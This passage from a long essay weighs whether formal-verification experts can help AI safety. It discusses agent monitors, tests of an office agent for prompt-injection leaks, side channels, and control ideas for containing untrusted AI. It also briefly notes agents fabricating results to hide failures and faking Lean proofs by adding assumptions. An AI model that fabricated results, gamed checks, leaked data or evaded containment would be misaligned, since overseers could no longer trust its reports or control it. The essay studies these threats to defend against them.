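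The proof that Alamdari and colleagues' monitor never gives a wrong verdict therefore assumes perfect labels. The models they tested labelled events with 77 to 79 percent accuracy in the delivery simulation and 87 to 99 percent in the other two. Even 98 percent accuracy may not be enough for a long task. If errors were independent, a model that accurate would label 100 events in a row correctly only about 13 percent of the time, and a single missed "secret read" can switch off the office agent's rule for the rest of the session. The experiments measured success against the same monitor with perfect labels, so they don't show whether the rules were right.

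*FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in a similar way but doesn't use temporal logic. It breaks the question of whether an agent's recorded actions were safe into small factual questions. For the office agent, these might be whether it opened a confidential file, whether it emailed someone outside, and whether the email revealed anything from the file. The system uses code to answer whatever it can from structured data and a language model to answer the rest. It then writes the rule in Dafny and uses an SMT solver to compute the verdict.

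Zhou and colleagues give the example of a trip to Paris with a budget of $800. If the traveller flies, the hotel booking has to start on the day of arrival. The agent stays within budget by spending $750, but books a flight that lands on 16 March and a hotel from 15 March. A language model that judges the whole record at once could easily overlook this mismatch, but the solver will always detect it once it has the two dates.

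They tested FormalJudge on records from seven agents. The table gives the average accuracy over the seven. Every row uses Claude Opus 4.5 as the underlying model.

| Method | Unsafe actions | Broken user requirements | Made-up results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model judges the record | 59.9% | 66.2% | 65.4% |
| Language model can also write Python checks | 66.4% | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| FormalJudge | 76.2% | 74.8% | 93.7% |

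The gain is largest for agents that made up results to hide a failure. A 7-billion-parameter model used inside FormalJudge also caught more than 90 percent of the deceptions by an agent ten times its size. But the "correct" answers came from a majority vote of three leading models, one of which was Claude Opus 4.5 itself. The table therefore measures agreement with those models, which may make the same mistakes.

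It's also unclear how much the formal part contributes. Once the facts are settled, the solver only has to evaluate a formula with known values, which a few lines of ordinary code could do. Much of the gain may come from asking small questions instead of one large one. To find out, someone would have to replace the solver with a Python program and keep the small questions the same. Zhou and colleagues found that the remaining errors came mainly from the language model, which sometimes chose the wrong questions or gave wrong answers.

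FormalJudge owes more to the provable safety agenda than the work on information flow does, since Zhou and colleagues cite the guaranteed safe AI paper in arguing for formal verification. Here the agenda helped spread an idea among AI researchers, which is useful but doesn't count as recruiting a verification researcher.

### Searching for a violation

Property-based testing is related to proof but takes less work. The programmer states a property that should always hold, and a tool generates many inputs and looks for one that violates it. For insertion sort, the property could be that the output is in order, and the tool would try random lists, including empty ones and ones with duplicates. When it finds a failure, it looks for a simpler input that still fails, so the programmer gets a list of two numbers instead of fifty.

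About a million developers use Hypothesis, Hatfield-Dodds's Python library, to test programs directly against properties. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) distinguishes a property, something that must always or never be true, from a specification, which describes what the whole system does. Developers who test against properties don't have to write the full specification. This suits AI agents, because nobody can specify everything a good office agent should do, but it's easy to state a few things it must never do.

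A test for the office agent could look like this:

```
for any files, emails and request:
    put a random code word in each confidential file
    run the agent
    check that no external email contains a code word
```

The tool would vary the number of files, the wording of the request, where an attacker hides an instruction, and how many harmless steps come first. If the agent leaked a code word in a case with twelve files and a long conversation, the tool would remove files and messages one at a time until it had the smallest case in which the agent still leaked the word. A developer can learn much more from that case than from a failure rate.

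A generator produces new cases for each test, while a fixed benchmark such as AgentDojo has the same 97 tasks every time. Developers can tune an agent to pass those tasks, and a model may have seen them during training.

The code word catches copying but not paraphrase. A more thorough way to test for noninterference would be to run the agent twice with different merger plans and compare what it sends to Dana. Since a model's answers vary even when the plan is the same, the tester would need to run each version many times and look for a difference that chance can't explain.

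Agents are also much slower and more expensive to run than sorting functions. Hypothesis can try a sorting function on hundreds of lists in about a second, but one run of an agent may take minutes. Simplifying a failure takes many more runs, and the agent may not fail every time on the same input. If 1,000 random cases produce no leak, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the leak rate is below about 0.3 percent for cases of that kind. But an attacker doesn't choose cases at random and needs to find only one that leaks. If one case in 10,000 leaks, 1,000 random tests will miss the leak about 90 percent of the time.

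### Does any proof rule out code injection?

Adam Chlipala, a verification researcher at MIT, argued in 2026 that a proof can protect a system even from attacks nobody has thought of. His argument concerns code injection, where an attacker gets a system to run code the attacker has chosen. One classic method is to send more data than the memory reserved for it can hold, so that the excess overwrites the program's instructions. There are many other methods, and attackers keep inventing more, so a defender can't list them all.

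Chlipala argues that proving a program correct can rule out code-injection attacks. Suppose a specification forbids at least one behaviour that the system's programming language can express, and somebody has proved that the program meets the specification on every input. If an attacker could inject arbitrary code, they could make the program do the forbidden thing. The program would then violate its specification on that input, which contradicts the proof, so no such attack exists.

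Even a very weak specification can be useful for security. Chlipala's example is an online service that adds positive numbers, with a specification that requires only that every output be positive. An attacker who could run any code could make the service return zero, so proving that the service meets this specification rules out every attack that would let someone run any code.

The argument is valid, but the proof has to describe the actual machine being attacked. If it treats memory as a set of variables that can't overflow, it doesn't cover an overflow in the real computer. The argument also rules out only injected code that can do what the specification forbids. An attacker who could make the service return any positive number could give every customer wrong sums without violating the specification.

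Another limit is side channels, which are ways to learn a secret from something other than the system's official output, such as how long it takes to answer. If the office agent takes two seconds longer to reply when the merger plan is in the folder it searched, Dana could learn that the plan exists from the timing of ordinary emails, without injecting any code or receiving a forbidden word. Chlipala acknowledges that specifications sometimes overlook timing leaks. FIDES's guarantee excludes timing and the size of network messages, and Garby and colleagues' theorem allows a secret to affect whether a program finishes. A leak may reveal only one yes-or-no answer at a time, but an attacker who can trigger it repeatedly may recover the whole secret.

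Learned components are a bigger problem for agents. Prompt injection doesn't require injecting any code. When the model follows instructions in Dana's email and forwards the merger plan, the surrounding program may be working exactly as its programmers intended, because its job is to carry out the model's requests. Proving that the program does this correctly would not prevent the attack.

The company can solve this part of the problem by choosing a specification that doesn't depend on the model. For example, it can prove that the surrounding software lets nothing labelled confidential leave the company, whatever the model outputs. Odersky's system works this way. By Chlipala's argument, such a proof also rules out an attacker taking over the software, because that attacker could break the rule.

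But much of what Ann wants from the agent depends on the model. If she asks for a summary of three emails, one of them could contain an instruction to leave the summary empty. Costa and colleagues point out that their design doesn't prevent this, because the attack changes only the text and not the agent's actions. Ruling it out by proof would require specifying what a good summary is and then proving that the model writes one. Chlipala accepts that the argument doesn't extend to systems in which a learned component is central to meeting the specification, and most of what people want from an office agent depends on such a component.

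## Where do their skills fail to carry over?

Formal verification requires a precise specification, but nobody can write one for a good email summary or for much of what AI safety is concerned with. In 2021 Quinn Dougherty, who later wrote the newsletter on guaranteed safe AI, considered whether an expert in verification tools could expect to help prevent an AI catastrophe. Dougherty enjoys working in proof assistants but gave a probability of two-thirds to three-quarters that the answer is no.

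### Specifications and adoption

One reason for this pessimism was that nobody knows how to specify a safe AI. People might one day find a definition that a computer can check, but they might instead find one that is too hard to check in practice, or none at all, and then a verification researcher would have nothing to prove.

The usefulness of a proof also depends on how harm comes about. If a catastrophe began with one component breaking one rule, a proof about that component could prevent it. Dougherty thought harm was more likely to build up from the average behaviour of many systems. Reducing bugs would not prevent this, because each system would already be doing roughly what its seller promised while people gradually lost the ability to supervise it.

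Nora Ammann (2025) replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a safety specification doesn't have to describe everything people value. It can list states that a system must never enter, or sometimes require even less. Suppose a simple, trusted controller can bring a power grid back to safety from some states but not others. A cleverer AI controller then only has to keep the grid in those recoverable states. The software looks a couple of steps ahead and hands control to the simple controller if the grid is about to leave them. This is a good answer for power grids, but it doesn't help with a slow loss of supervision, because nobody can list the states to avoid.

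Dougherty's other reason was that experts can't make developers use what they prove. Dougherty imagined that researchers discover in 2035 how to train AI systems that reliably pursue the goals people give them, and that companies sell products based on the discovery within a few years. Under commercial pressure, programmers make the software fall back silently on an older method whenever something goes wrong. In 2043 somebody publishes a full specification of the 2035 method, with a way to certify software against it, and nobody uses it. If the specification had come out in 2036, a standards body could have acted on it before the products existed.

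The history of the field supports this. Tony Hoare admitted in 1995 that he had expected programmers to welcome formal methods, but that large programs had failed mostly because of bad management or poor analysis of what people needed. The objection is weaker now than it was in 2021, because Jane Street, Microsoft and Google have started to verify more of their software. But these companies chose code where mistakes cost them money, and that motive gives them no reason to adopt a proof that mainly protects other people.

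Dougherty pointed out that if strict rules required verified software, companies would have their own reason to hire verification researchers and wouldn't need altruists. If there were no rules, altruists would have little influence. Altruists could do the most good while the rules are still being debated, which favours recruiting a few people who can help write a technical standard.

### What Dougherty kept

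By 2025 Dougherty had given up on using formal methods to specify human values, because a powerful AI that optimises for a written formula will find the cases where the formula differs from what people intended. Dougherty had also given up on using them to prove neural networks correct, because compact proofs require too many resources.

Dougherty still wanted to harden infrastructure, which means proving that software such as SSH, the standard program for logging in to remote computers, has no exploitable bugs. An AI that escaped its developer's control would find it harder to do damage if such software were secure. A researcher who works on containing untrusted AI systems told Dougherty that their own plan relied heavily on SSH and asked for help making sure it wasn't broken.

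The second use Dougherty kept is a checked interface. An AI may affect the world only by submitting code with a proof that the code meets a specification people have written, so nobody has to understand the AI itself. This works best for code that only computes a result, because code that sends messages or changes files is much harder to specify. Dougherty regards both uses as layers of defence that can fail, since an attacker may still use side channels. Dougherty also expects the work to be mostly long hours of engineering.

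The newsletter also changed focus. *Can we secure AI with formal methods?* (2025), an issue under its new name, announced a turn towards AI security and a grant for Dougherty to work on strategy and communication. An early 2026 issue narrowed the subject again, because others were publishing more about verified code generation than one newsletter could cover. Dougherty therefore moved on when the search for guarantees looked hopeless, as the fourth premise of the recruitment argument requires. But Dougherty already cared about AI risk in 2021, so this doesn't show how someone who entered AI safety for the theorems would behave.

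The two remaining uses need very different numbers of people. The seL4 proof took about half a person-day per line of C. At that rate, verifying 100,000 lines would take about 230 person-years. That is roughly a year's work for everyone in the world who can write such proofs, if Kleppmann's guess of a few hundred people is right. Even if AI makes this work many times faster, there is a lot of infrastructure to verify. *Funding formal methods for the cyberpocalypse* therefore proposes a fellowship that would quickly train many computer scientists, in several countries, to harden infrastructure with AI-assisted formal methods. MATS, an existing AI safety fellowship, could host it. MATS lasts 12 weeks, according to *The Great Security Update*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Kathleen Fisher of RAND and Byron Cook of Amazon's cloud division.

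Verifying less of a program is one way to need fewer experts. Dougherty and co-authors, in *How to solve secure program synthesis*, consider specifying only the critical parts, such as the code that handles credit card data, and leaving parts like the user interface to a language model. But almost any part of a program can affect security. For example, a badly placed button could lead someone to approve a payment they meant to refuse.

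A checked interface needs far fewer people, because a small group could design one specification language and one proof checker for every AI system that submits code. Each use would still need someone who knows the setting, such as a hospital or a power grid, to help with the specification. Dougherty's narrower scope is worst for experts in neural-network proofs and for theorists who want to model the world mathematically. The second group includes many of the people ARIA funded in 2024.

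### Can a proof about a model of the world help?

Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one of several approaches to AI safety, but argued in the 2024 talk that its advocates claim too much. Even a small language model has a few billion weights, far more than the tools can handle. Proofs also tend to treat the weights as exact real numbers, but computers round them. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, adding 1 to 10^16 and then subtracting 10^16 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Hatfield-Dodds thinks a proof that ignores rounding is irrelevant to the real network.

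Ammann largely agrees about the weights, and so does Steve Omohundro, Tegmark's co-author on *Provably safe systems*, in a comment on Ammann's post. Neither wants to prove things about large models. Omohundro would put a gatekeeper between the AI and the world that lets through only solutions with a valid proof. So the objection means recruits shouldn't spend their time trying to verify a leading model directly, but it doesn't refute guaranteed safe AI.

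Hatfield-Dodds also objects that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why. The talk's example is a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro about machines that make DNA. Hatfield-Dodds took it to require a proof that each sequence is safe for humans, which would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

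Ammann replies that a model can be reliable without being exact. For example, a model can correctly put a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. Similarly, one could show that a virus can't infect people without simulating a human body, by checking every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells and showing that no pair lets the virus in. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but it would never approve a virus that can enter a cell. Ammann concedes that this is still too hard. It would also cover only one kind of harm, since DNA can code for a toxin as well as for a virus.

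Omohundro answers that the proposal was much more modest. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else. Verification researchers know how to build such a machine, but the board would have to do the biology, so the proposal does shift the problem to the board. That can still be worthwhile, because the board can take months over a sequence and publish its reasons, and an AI can't get an exception from the machine by persuasion.

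These replies are much weaker for harm that depends on how people react. Ammann says that guaranteed safe AI suits well-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains, and doesn't expect it to produce safe chatbots. Rohin Shah asked under the post how anyone would build a reliable model of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. Shah knows both fields, since he started a doctorate in program synthesis (the automatic construction of programs from specifications) and joined the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in his fourth year to work on AI safety, according to the centre's profile *Rohin Shah*.

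Another commenter suggested an answer based on one of Ammann's ideas. If an AI must prove that its solution is the only correct one, it can't hide a message in its choice of solution. It can only give the answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit of information. If manipulating people takes some minimum number of bits, they could safely use the AI fewer times than that. But the commenter admitted that nobody knows the number and that the AI might also leak information through how long it takes to answer. The approach also wouldn't suit most chatbot requests, such as writing an email, because they have many good answers.

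### Does verified software replace other safety work?

Some advocates want AI to write verified software tools that people would use instead of generally capable AI. Hatfield-Dodds would welcome the tools but thinks machine learning will stay better at many tasks, so people will use it and someone will have to deal with its risks. A user can also easily turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and having a robot carry that out.

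Omohundro replies that an AI that only accepts formally stated problems and returns solutions with proofs doesn't need its own goals. He agrees that people could turn such a tool into an agent, and sees this as a reason to build infrastructure that no AI can subvert. That is a good argument for hardening infrastructure, but it doesn't answer Hatfield-Dodds's objection. As long as companies sell general agents because customers prefer them, safety researchers need to study how those agents behave, and most of that work isn't verification.

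The replies didn't persuade Hatfield-Dodds, who complained in the comments that advocates discuss well-understood, closed systems when asked whether guarantees are feasible, but near-future general AI when asked why guarantees matter. Hatfield-Dodds called the agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair because the guaranteed safe AI paper was less than a year old and funders were already paying for projects that would test it. ARIA has since dropped the larger phase of its industrial applications, so the most ambitious of those tests will not happen under its programme.

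Participants in the same discussion disagreed about how far software security counts as AI safety work. The case for recruitment depends heavily on the answer, because security is where verification skills transfer best. Hatfield-Dodds wants better software security but said it is "not really an AI safety agenda", then added that it can be part of one. Others answered that a developer's careful plans do little good if someone steals the model. I think protecting model weights or confining an AI agent should count fully as safety work, and verifying a payment system only a little.

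### Do recruits choose problems because they can specify them?

A verification paper usually needs a theorem, and a theorem needs a specification. Suppose one problem offers a 90 percent chance of a theorem worth 1 unit to AI safety, and another offers a 10 percent chance of a result worth 20. On average, the second is worth 2 units and the first 0.9, but a researcher who needs publications will probably choose the first.

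Neural-network verification research seems to have shown some preference for well-defined problems. Much of it concerns local robustness to tiny changes in an image, a property that can be stated in one line. The same subject attracted machine-learning researchers. In the interview *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Catherine Olsson, then an engineer at Google Brain, said that it had "a crank to turn", meaning that researchers agreed on the questions, the tools and what counted as progress. She thought it very unlikely that anyone would defeat a real system by slightly changing every pixel, but considered it a valuable toy problem. So verification researchers aren't alone in preferring well-defined problems, and starting with them can be sensible.

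ARIA's theory projects can't show whether recruits have this bias, because ARIA's call excluded problems that nobody can specify. Costa and colleagues gave up a stronger theorem about FIDES to keep the agent useful, which is some evidence against the bias.

A fair test of whether recruits favor problems that are easy to specify over problems that matter would start with a list of open safety problems. One group of judges would rate how much each problem matters and another how easy it is to specify, without knowing who works on what. The worry would be justified if recruits with unrestricted funding concentrated on the easily specified problems more than machine-learning researchers with similar funding did. It would also be supported if recruits kept proving a property after experiments had shown that it has little to do with real failures.

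### The pivot penalty

Researchers who do choose unfamiliar problems may do worse work at first. Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues measured this across science in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, published in Nature in 2025. They studied about 26 million papers from 1970 to 2020, as well as patents, and compared the journals each paper cites with the journals its authors had cited in the previous three years. If the vectors **a** and **b** record how often each journal appears in the old and new references, the size of the pivot is

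1 − (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|).

Suppose a researcher's earlier references were split equally between a programming-languages journal and a verification journal. A new paper has a pivot of 0.5 if it cites the verification journal and a machine-learning journal equally, and a pivot of 1 if it cites only the machine-learning journal.

Hill and colleagues found that about 7.4 percent of the papers with the smallest pivots were among the 5 percent most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2 percent of those with the largest. The penalty appeared in nearly every field and at every career stage, and it has grown over five decades. It also appeared among researchers who turned to COVID-19 during the pandemic, probably the closest parallel to scientists who change subject because of an urgent danger.

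The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review of an earlier version, mentions the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer as other possible explanations. It also questions measuring distance by journal instead of field, and argues that the paper says too little about the benefits of pivoting.

The result applies only loosely to AI safety, because citations measure attention from other researchers. A proof that secures a widely used program may get fewer citations than a mediocre paper on a fashionable AI topic. The ratio of 2.2 to 7.4, about 30 percent, therefore doesn't measure the value of a recruit's safety work relative to a specialist's.

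The measure also covers only the previous three years of a researcher's work. A verification researcher who has published on AI safety for longer than that no longer counts as pivoting, so the penalty applies to the move itself and doesn't show that people who stay remain less productive. The penalty also depends on how far the researcher moves. For someone who has studied information-flow control for decades, applying it to agents is a much shorter move than designing experiments on deceptive language models. The study gives a funder some reason to expect better early results from shorter moves, but researchers are also most likely to make those moves without help.

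### What do they have to learn?

Recruits making the longer moves need to know how to train and evaluate models. A language model's score can change with the wording of a prompt, the software around it or the number of attempts it gets. Someone who has never run such experiments may mistake one of these effects for a discovery.

They also need experimental statistics, because test results vary by chance in a way that proofs don't. For example, an agent might leak a secret in 6 of 100 runs before a fix and 3 of 100 afterwards. If the fix did nothing, chance alone would still produce a difference at least this large about 30 percent of the time. If the agent leaked the secret in 60 of 1,000 runs before and 30 of 1,000 afterwards, chance alone would very rarely produce such a difference.

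Threat modelling is partly familiar, especially to researchers who have verified cryptographic protocols. But their papers usually start with a fixed description of what the attacker can do, while much of the work in AI safety is deciding who the attacker is, including whether it could be the model itself.

The most encouraging case is Daniel Ziegler, who had helped prove a file system correct as an undergraduate and had almost no experience of machine learning. He told Wiblin and Harris that he left a doctorate at Stanford after two weeks and later spent about six weeks preparing for an interview with OpenAI's safety team. With a housemate, he worked through a list of about 50 papers on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and reproduced a handful of them, sometimes programming 12 hours a day. He got the job, but he was an unusually strong candidate, he joined a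 team that already had a research plan, and this was in 2018, when the field was much smaller.

*How to be an AI safety research engineer* advises people to allow about a year to learn and find a job, though good programmers may need less. 80,000 Hours thinks strong software engineers can apply for supporting roles in experimental research straight away, even without a background in machine learning. But it associates leading such research with a doctorate from a top machine-learning programme. A professor of programming languages who wants to lead an AI safety group therefore faces a longer transition than a student who wants to join one.

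Some people should probably switch entirely to alignment research. One researcher who had worked on both machine learning for verification and AI alignment told Dougherty in 2021 that most altruists who would be good at verification would be nearly as good at alignment research, and would do more good there. That advice is for people who already care about AI risk and are willing to start again. For a funder, the length of the grant matters as much as the researcher's willingness, because someone who spends a year learning has six months left on an 18-month grant but four years left on a five-year one.

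## Are human verification experts still needed when AI writes the proofs?

The value of recruits' existing skills is changing. In July 2025, the blockchain software company Category spent four person-weeks on a Rocq proof that every accepted transaction can pay its fees. Its engineers wrote the proof by hand because AI agents weren't yet much help. They now say they wouldn't be surprised if agents could do more than 95 percent of it.

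### What AI systems can prove

Max Tegmark's group measures progress with a task it calls vericoding, in which a person writes a specification and an AI has to write both a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) gives success rates of 82 percent in Dafny, 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean. On the easier task of proving that an existing program is correct, success had risen from 68 to 96 percent in a year.

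The Lean figure is now badly out of date. In a master's thesis supervised by Tegmark, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) repeated the test on 423 of the Lean tasks.

| Model and setup | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 in the original 2025 test | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.4 in nearly the same test | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.4 as an agent, up to 10 calls to the model | 60.3% |
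| GPT-5.4 as an agent, up to 50 calls | 95.0% |

The newer model alone made little difference. Most of the gain came from letting it reason before answering, build on its failed attempts and search Lean's mathematical library. The ten-call version cost about $65 for all the tasks, or 15 cents each. The 95 percent isn't directly comparable with Tegmark's 27 percent, because Yao left out tasks with less reliable specifications, such as those a language model had translated from ordinary documentation.

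Benchmark programs are short, but AI systems have also verified software that many people use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, the start-up that Jason Gross co-founded, on the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The two companies started from fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs and look for crashes. Claude then proved that 239 test programs don't crash on any input under 64 MB. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, and Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs during the work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that this took a few weeks. The far shorter seL4 proof took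 20 person-years.

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced proofs about Signal, whose encryption WhatsApp also uses. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes about 6.5 million lines of Lean that AI agents wrote to prove security properties of Signal's machine code. One of these properties is forward secrecy, which means someone who steals a phone's current keys can't use them to read earlier messages. The four-week project covered a small program that uses Signal's library for one-to-one chats, and it left out key generation, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out. Tegmark had said a year earlier that his own group was verifying Signal.

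AI has written very large proofs in mathematics too. By mid-November 2026, Anthropic had produced a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the company Axiom had done the same for the classification of finite simple groups. The original proof of the classification is spread over hundreds of journal articles.

### High Voltage

Galois' *High Voltage* describes a smaller test on security software. Galois, a company with decades of experience in formal methods, and Math, Inc., which builds AI agents for writing formal proofs, are each trying to verify about 1,200 lines of code in the Linux kernel. The code carries out the WireGuard handshake, in which two computers agree on encryption keys before setting up a private connection. RAND's Center for AI, Security and Technology conceived and funded the project.

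Galois is using Rocq with VST, a mature set of tools for verifying C programs. Math, Inc. is using Lean, whose tools for this kind of work are newer. Both teams want to prove that the code follows the WireGuard protocol and never misuses memory. At the seL4 rate, this would take one team nearly three person-years, and Galois hopes to cut such work to days or weeks. If the attempt fails, the teams will document exactly where the tools or the AI fell short.

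Neither team appears to have announced a result by early December 2026. The original question was whether AI can verify real security code quickly, and the Signal proofs already provide much of the answer. High Voltage could still show how much the choice of tools matters, since both teams are working on the same code.

### Which steps still need people?

Verification involves choosing a property, writing it as a specification, finding a proof, checking it, and updating it when the program changes. AI has taken over some of these steps much more than others.

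AI has made the most progress on finding proofs. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, written when Claude Code was new, reports that the agent could complete many complex steps but needed an expert as its "project manager". DeepMind's prover agents now work autonomously once people have approved the specification, and they flagged only about 1 percent of the Signal code for closer human review. Experts still help with harder targets. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about an entire Linux program running on an ordinary PC processor, and describes its method as combining frontier models with expert guidance. Anthropic also has a list of libraries for which it has a specification but no proof.

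Software has always done most of the checking, but AI-written proofs make this step harder. Lean lets users assume a statement without proving it, so an agent can "prove" anything by adding the right assumption. Yao's test rejects answers that use this and several similar tricks. The checker can also have bugs. In 2026, Lean's developers fixed one that affected the soundness of its core. Large proofs can also be hard to run through a checker. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the mathematician who writes the Lean blog Xena ran out of memory trying to check it. Anthropic then lent the blogger a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory. Solving these problems takes a few people who understand proof checkers very well, but one good checker can serve everybody.

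Maintenance used to be a strong reason not to verify software, because a small change to the code could break a proof that had taken months. The US defence research agency DARPA funded work on repairing such proofs, including Galois' *REVERSER* project on cryptographic code. If a new proof takes an AI a few hours, developers can replace the old one. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes engineers who verify code while still writing it. People are still needed when the purpose of the program changes. If Signal's developers wanted to extend the proofs to group chats, for example, someone would have to decide what a member who has left the group may still read.

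AI also drafts specifications, and it does this best when an existing source already determines how the code should behave. Anthropic had the fuzz tests. Microsoft derives its specifications from published cryptographic standards, and Claude used the standard for the zlib compression format to verify the Linux kernel's implementation. DeepMind's agent needed more help. People guided it while it wrote the specifications, and human experts reviewed every one, according to Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs* (2026).

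That review can be a lot of work. The Signal proofs rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, including the specifications and a description of how the processor behaves. That is only one line for every 250 lines of proof, but an expert who could carefully review 200 lines a day would still need about 130 working days. Later projects can reuse the description of the processor, so they should need less review.

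Choosing the property to prove is the least automated step, though an AI can find some unwritten rules by reading code. Logic bugs, where a program breaks a rule that its developers never wrote down, rarely cause a crash or anything else that ordinary tools detect. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest methods worked best.

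Over many years, cryptographers had worked out most of what a secure messenger like Signal should guarantee, and by 2016 academics had proved that the protocol's design had some of these properties. Nobody has a comparable list of guarantees for AI agents. For the office agent, someone first had to notice that a ban on emailing the merger plan doesn't cover paraphrases or timing leaks.

### A valid proof of the wrong specification

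Suppose a programmer asks an AI for a verified sorting function in Lean, but specifies only that the output must be in order. The AI could return this:

```
def sort (l : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem sort_correct (l : List Nat) :
    List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (sort l) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The theorem states that no number in the output is larger than a later one. An empty list has no numbers, so the proof is a single term and Lean accepts it.

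The programmer notices the mistake and adds that the output must have "the same elements" as the input. Some of the ways to write this as a formula are wrong too.

| Specification | A wrong program that meets it | Output for [3, 1, 3] |
|---|---|---|
| In order | Return the empty list | [] |
| In order, with the same set of numbers | Sort and drop duplicates | [1, 3] |
| In order, with the same set of numbers and the same length | Drop duplicates, then repeat the smallest number to fill the list | [1, 1, 3] |
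| In order, with every number as often as in the input | None | [1, 3, 3] |

The third specification looks reasonable, and a tired reviewer could easily approve it. A reviewer with verification training would be more likely to ask which bad programs it allows and to test it on a list with duplicates.

Trying to prove a specification does catch some mistakes. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. In the real theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so anyone who forgets to exclude zero gets a false statement. No AI can prove it, and the failed attempt reveals the mistake.

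The sorting specifications have the opposite fault of being too weak, and a weaker statement is usually easier to prove. A successful proof is therefore good evidence that a specification can be met, but no evidence that it requires enough. Mistakes in software specifications are often of this kind, because people forget requirements that seem obvious to them.

Axiom's theorem shows how hard it can be to check a statement by reading it. The definitions it depends on take up about 5,600 lines of AI-written code. The Xena blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and considered the proof itself the best evidence that they are right. This is sensible for a theorem that lists every finite simple group, since leaving one out would make the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. But the proof could still succeed if a definition were too broad.

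People also sometimes assume that a proof covers more than it does. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" could easily assume it does.

The same thing can happen with software. The blogger kirancodes examined a compression library with a proof that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, for any file under a gigabyte. This is an important property, but a program that leaves every file unchanged would satisfy it too. The proof also doesn't cover decompressing a malicious file that the library didn't create.

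One defence is to test the specification on programs that should fail it. Chaudhuri and colleagues put two old, real bugs back into Signal and obtained proofs that each version violated one of their security theorems. The programmer with the sorting function could likewise test the specification on the three wrong programs in the table. AI can easily produce many candidate programs, but someone still has to decide which of them are wrong.

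### Do recruits lose or gain value?

There is a good case that AI makes human verification experts less valuable. Much of their advantage comes from being able to write difficult proofs, which was valuable because so few people could do it. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that AI can now automate the hardest and slowest parts of verification and make the rest easier for non-experts. A safety researcher who understands AI agents but has never used a proof assistant might soon get further than a proof expert who doesn't understand agents.

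Demand for experts could instead grow. Kleppmann expects people to verify much more software once proofs take less work. AI-written code adds to the demand for verification, and companies such as Jane Street are already hiring. Every new project needs a specification, so people who can judge specifications would become more important.

Which effect is larger depends on how much human work remains in each project. Suppose a project used to take 100 days of expert time, 80 for the proof and 20 for everything else. If AI does the whole proof, total demand for experts falls unless the number of projects grows at least fivefold. In general, if a share *s* of the work remains, the number of projects has to grow by a factor of at least 1/*s* to keep demand from falling, which means twentyfold if 5 percent remains.

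Growth on that scale is possible, given that Claude got through 123 libraries in a few weeks. But each library needed very little specification work, because the fuzz tests already existed. Many of the new projects will probably be like this, and will add a lot of verified code without adding much demand for experts.

The companies behind the largest projects still wanted experienced people. Nickolai Zeldovich is a coauthor of Anthropic's work on the libraries, and Tej Chajed is a coauthor of DeepMind's work on Signal. Both had worked on FSCQ, the verified file system that Daniel Ziegler helped with as an undergraduate. Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who led the work on compact proofs, are also coauthors of the Anthropic paper. This is some evidence that expertise still matters, though the first projects of any kind tend to need more experts than later ones.

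The value of a recruit depends on which part of verification they are good at. Researchers whose main strength is writing long proofs in Rocq have probably already lost much of their advantage, while those who have spent years working out what a protocol or an operating system should guarantee have probably gained, because they can now get a specification proved in weeks. The gain is greatest in areas without standards or existing tests, which include most of what safety researchers want from AI agents.

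Funders who expect verification expertise to lose value should hire people who know AI systems well and let them use AI for the proofs. They should be especially wary of paying students to spend five years learning proof techniques. If funders expect the expertise to gain value, they should soon hire a few experienced specification writers, because others will reuse the first specifications for widely used software and AI agents, and an omission could spread to many later projects. On the present evidence, both expectations are partly right, and grants of one to three years to people who already have verification experience seem better than long training programmes.

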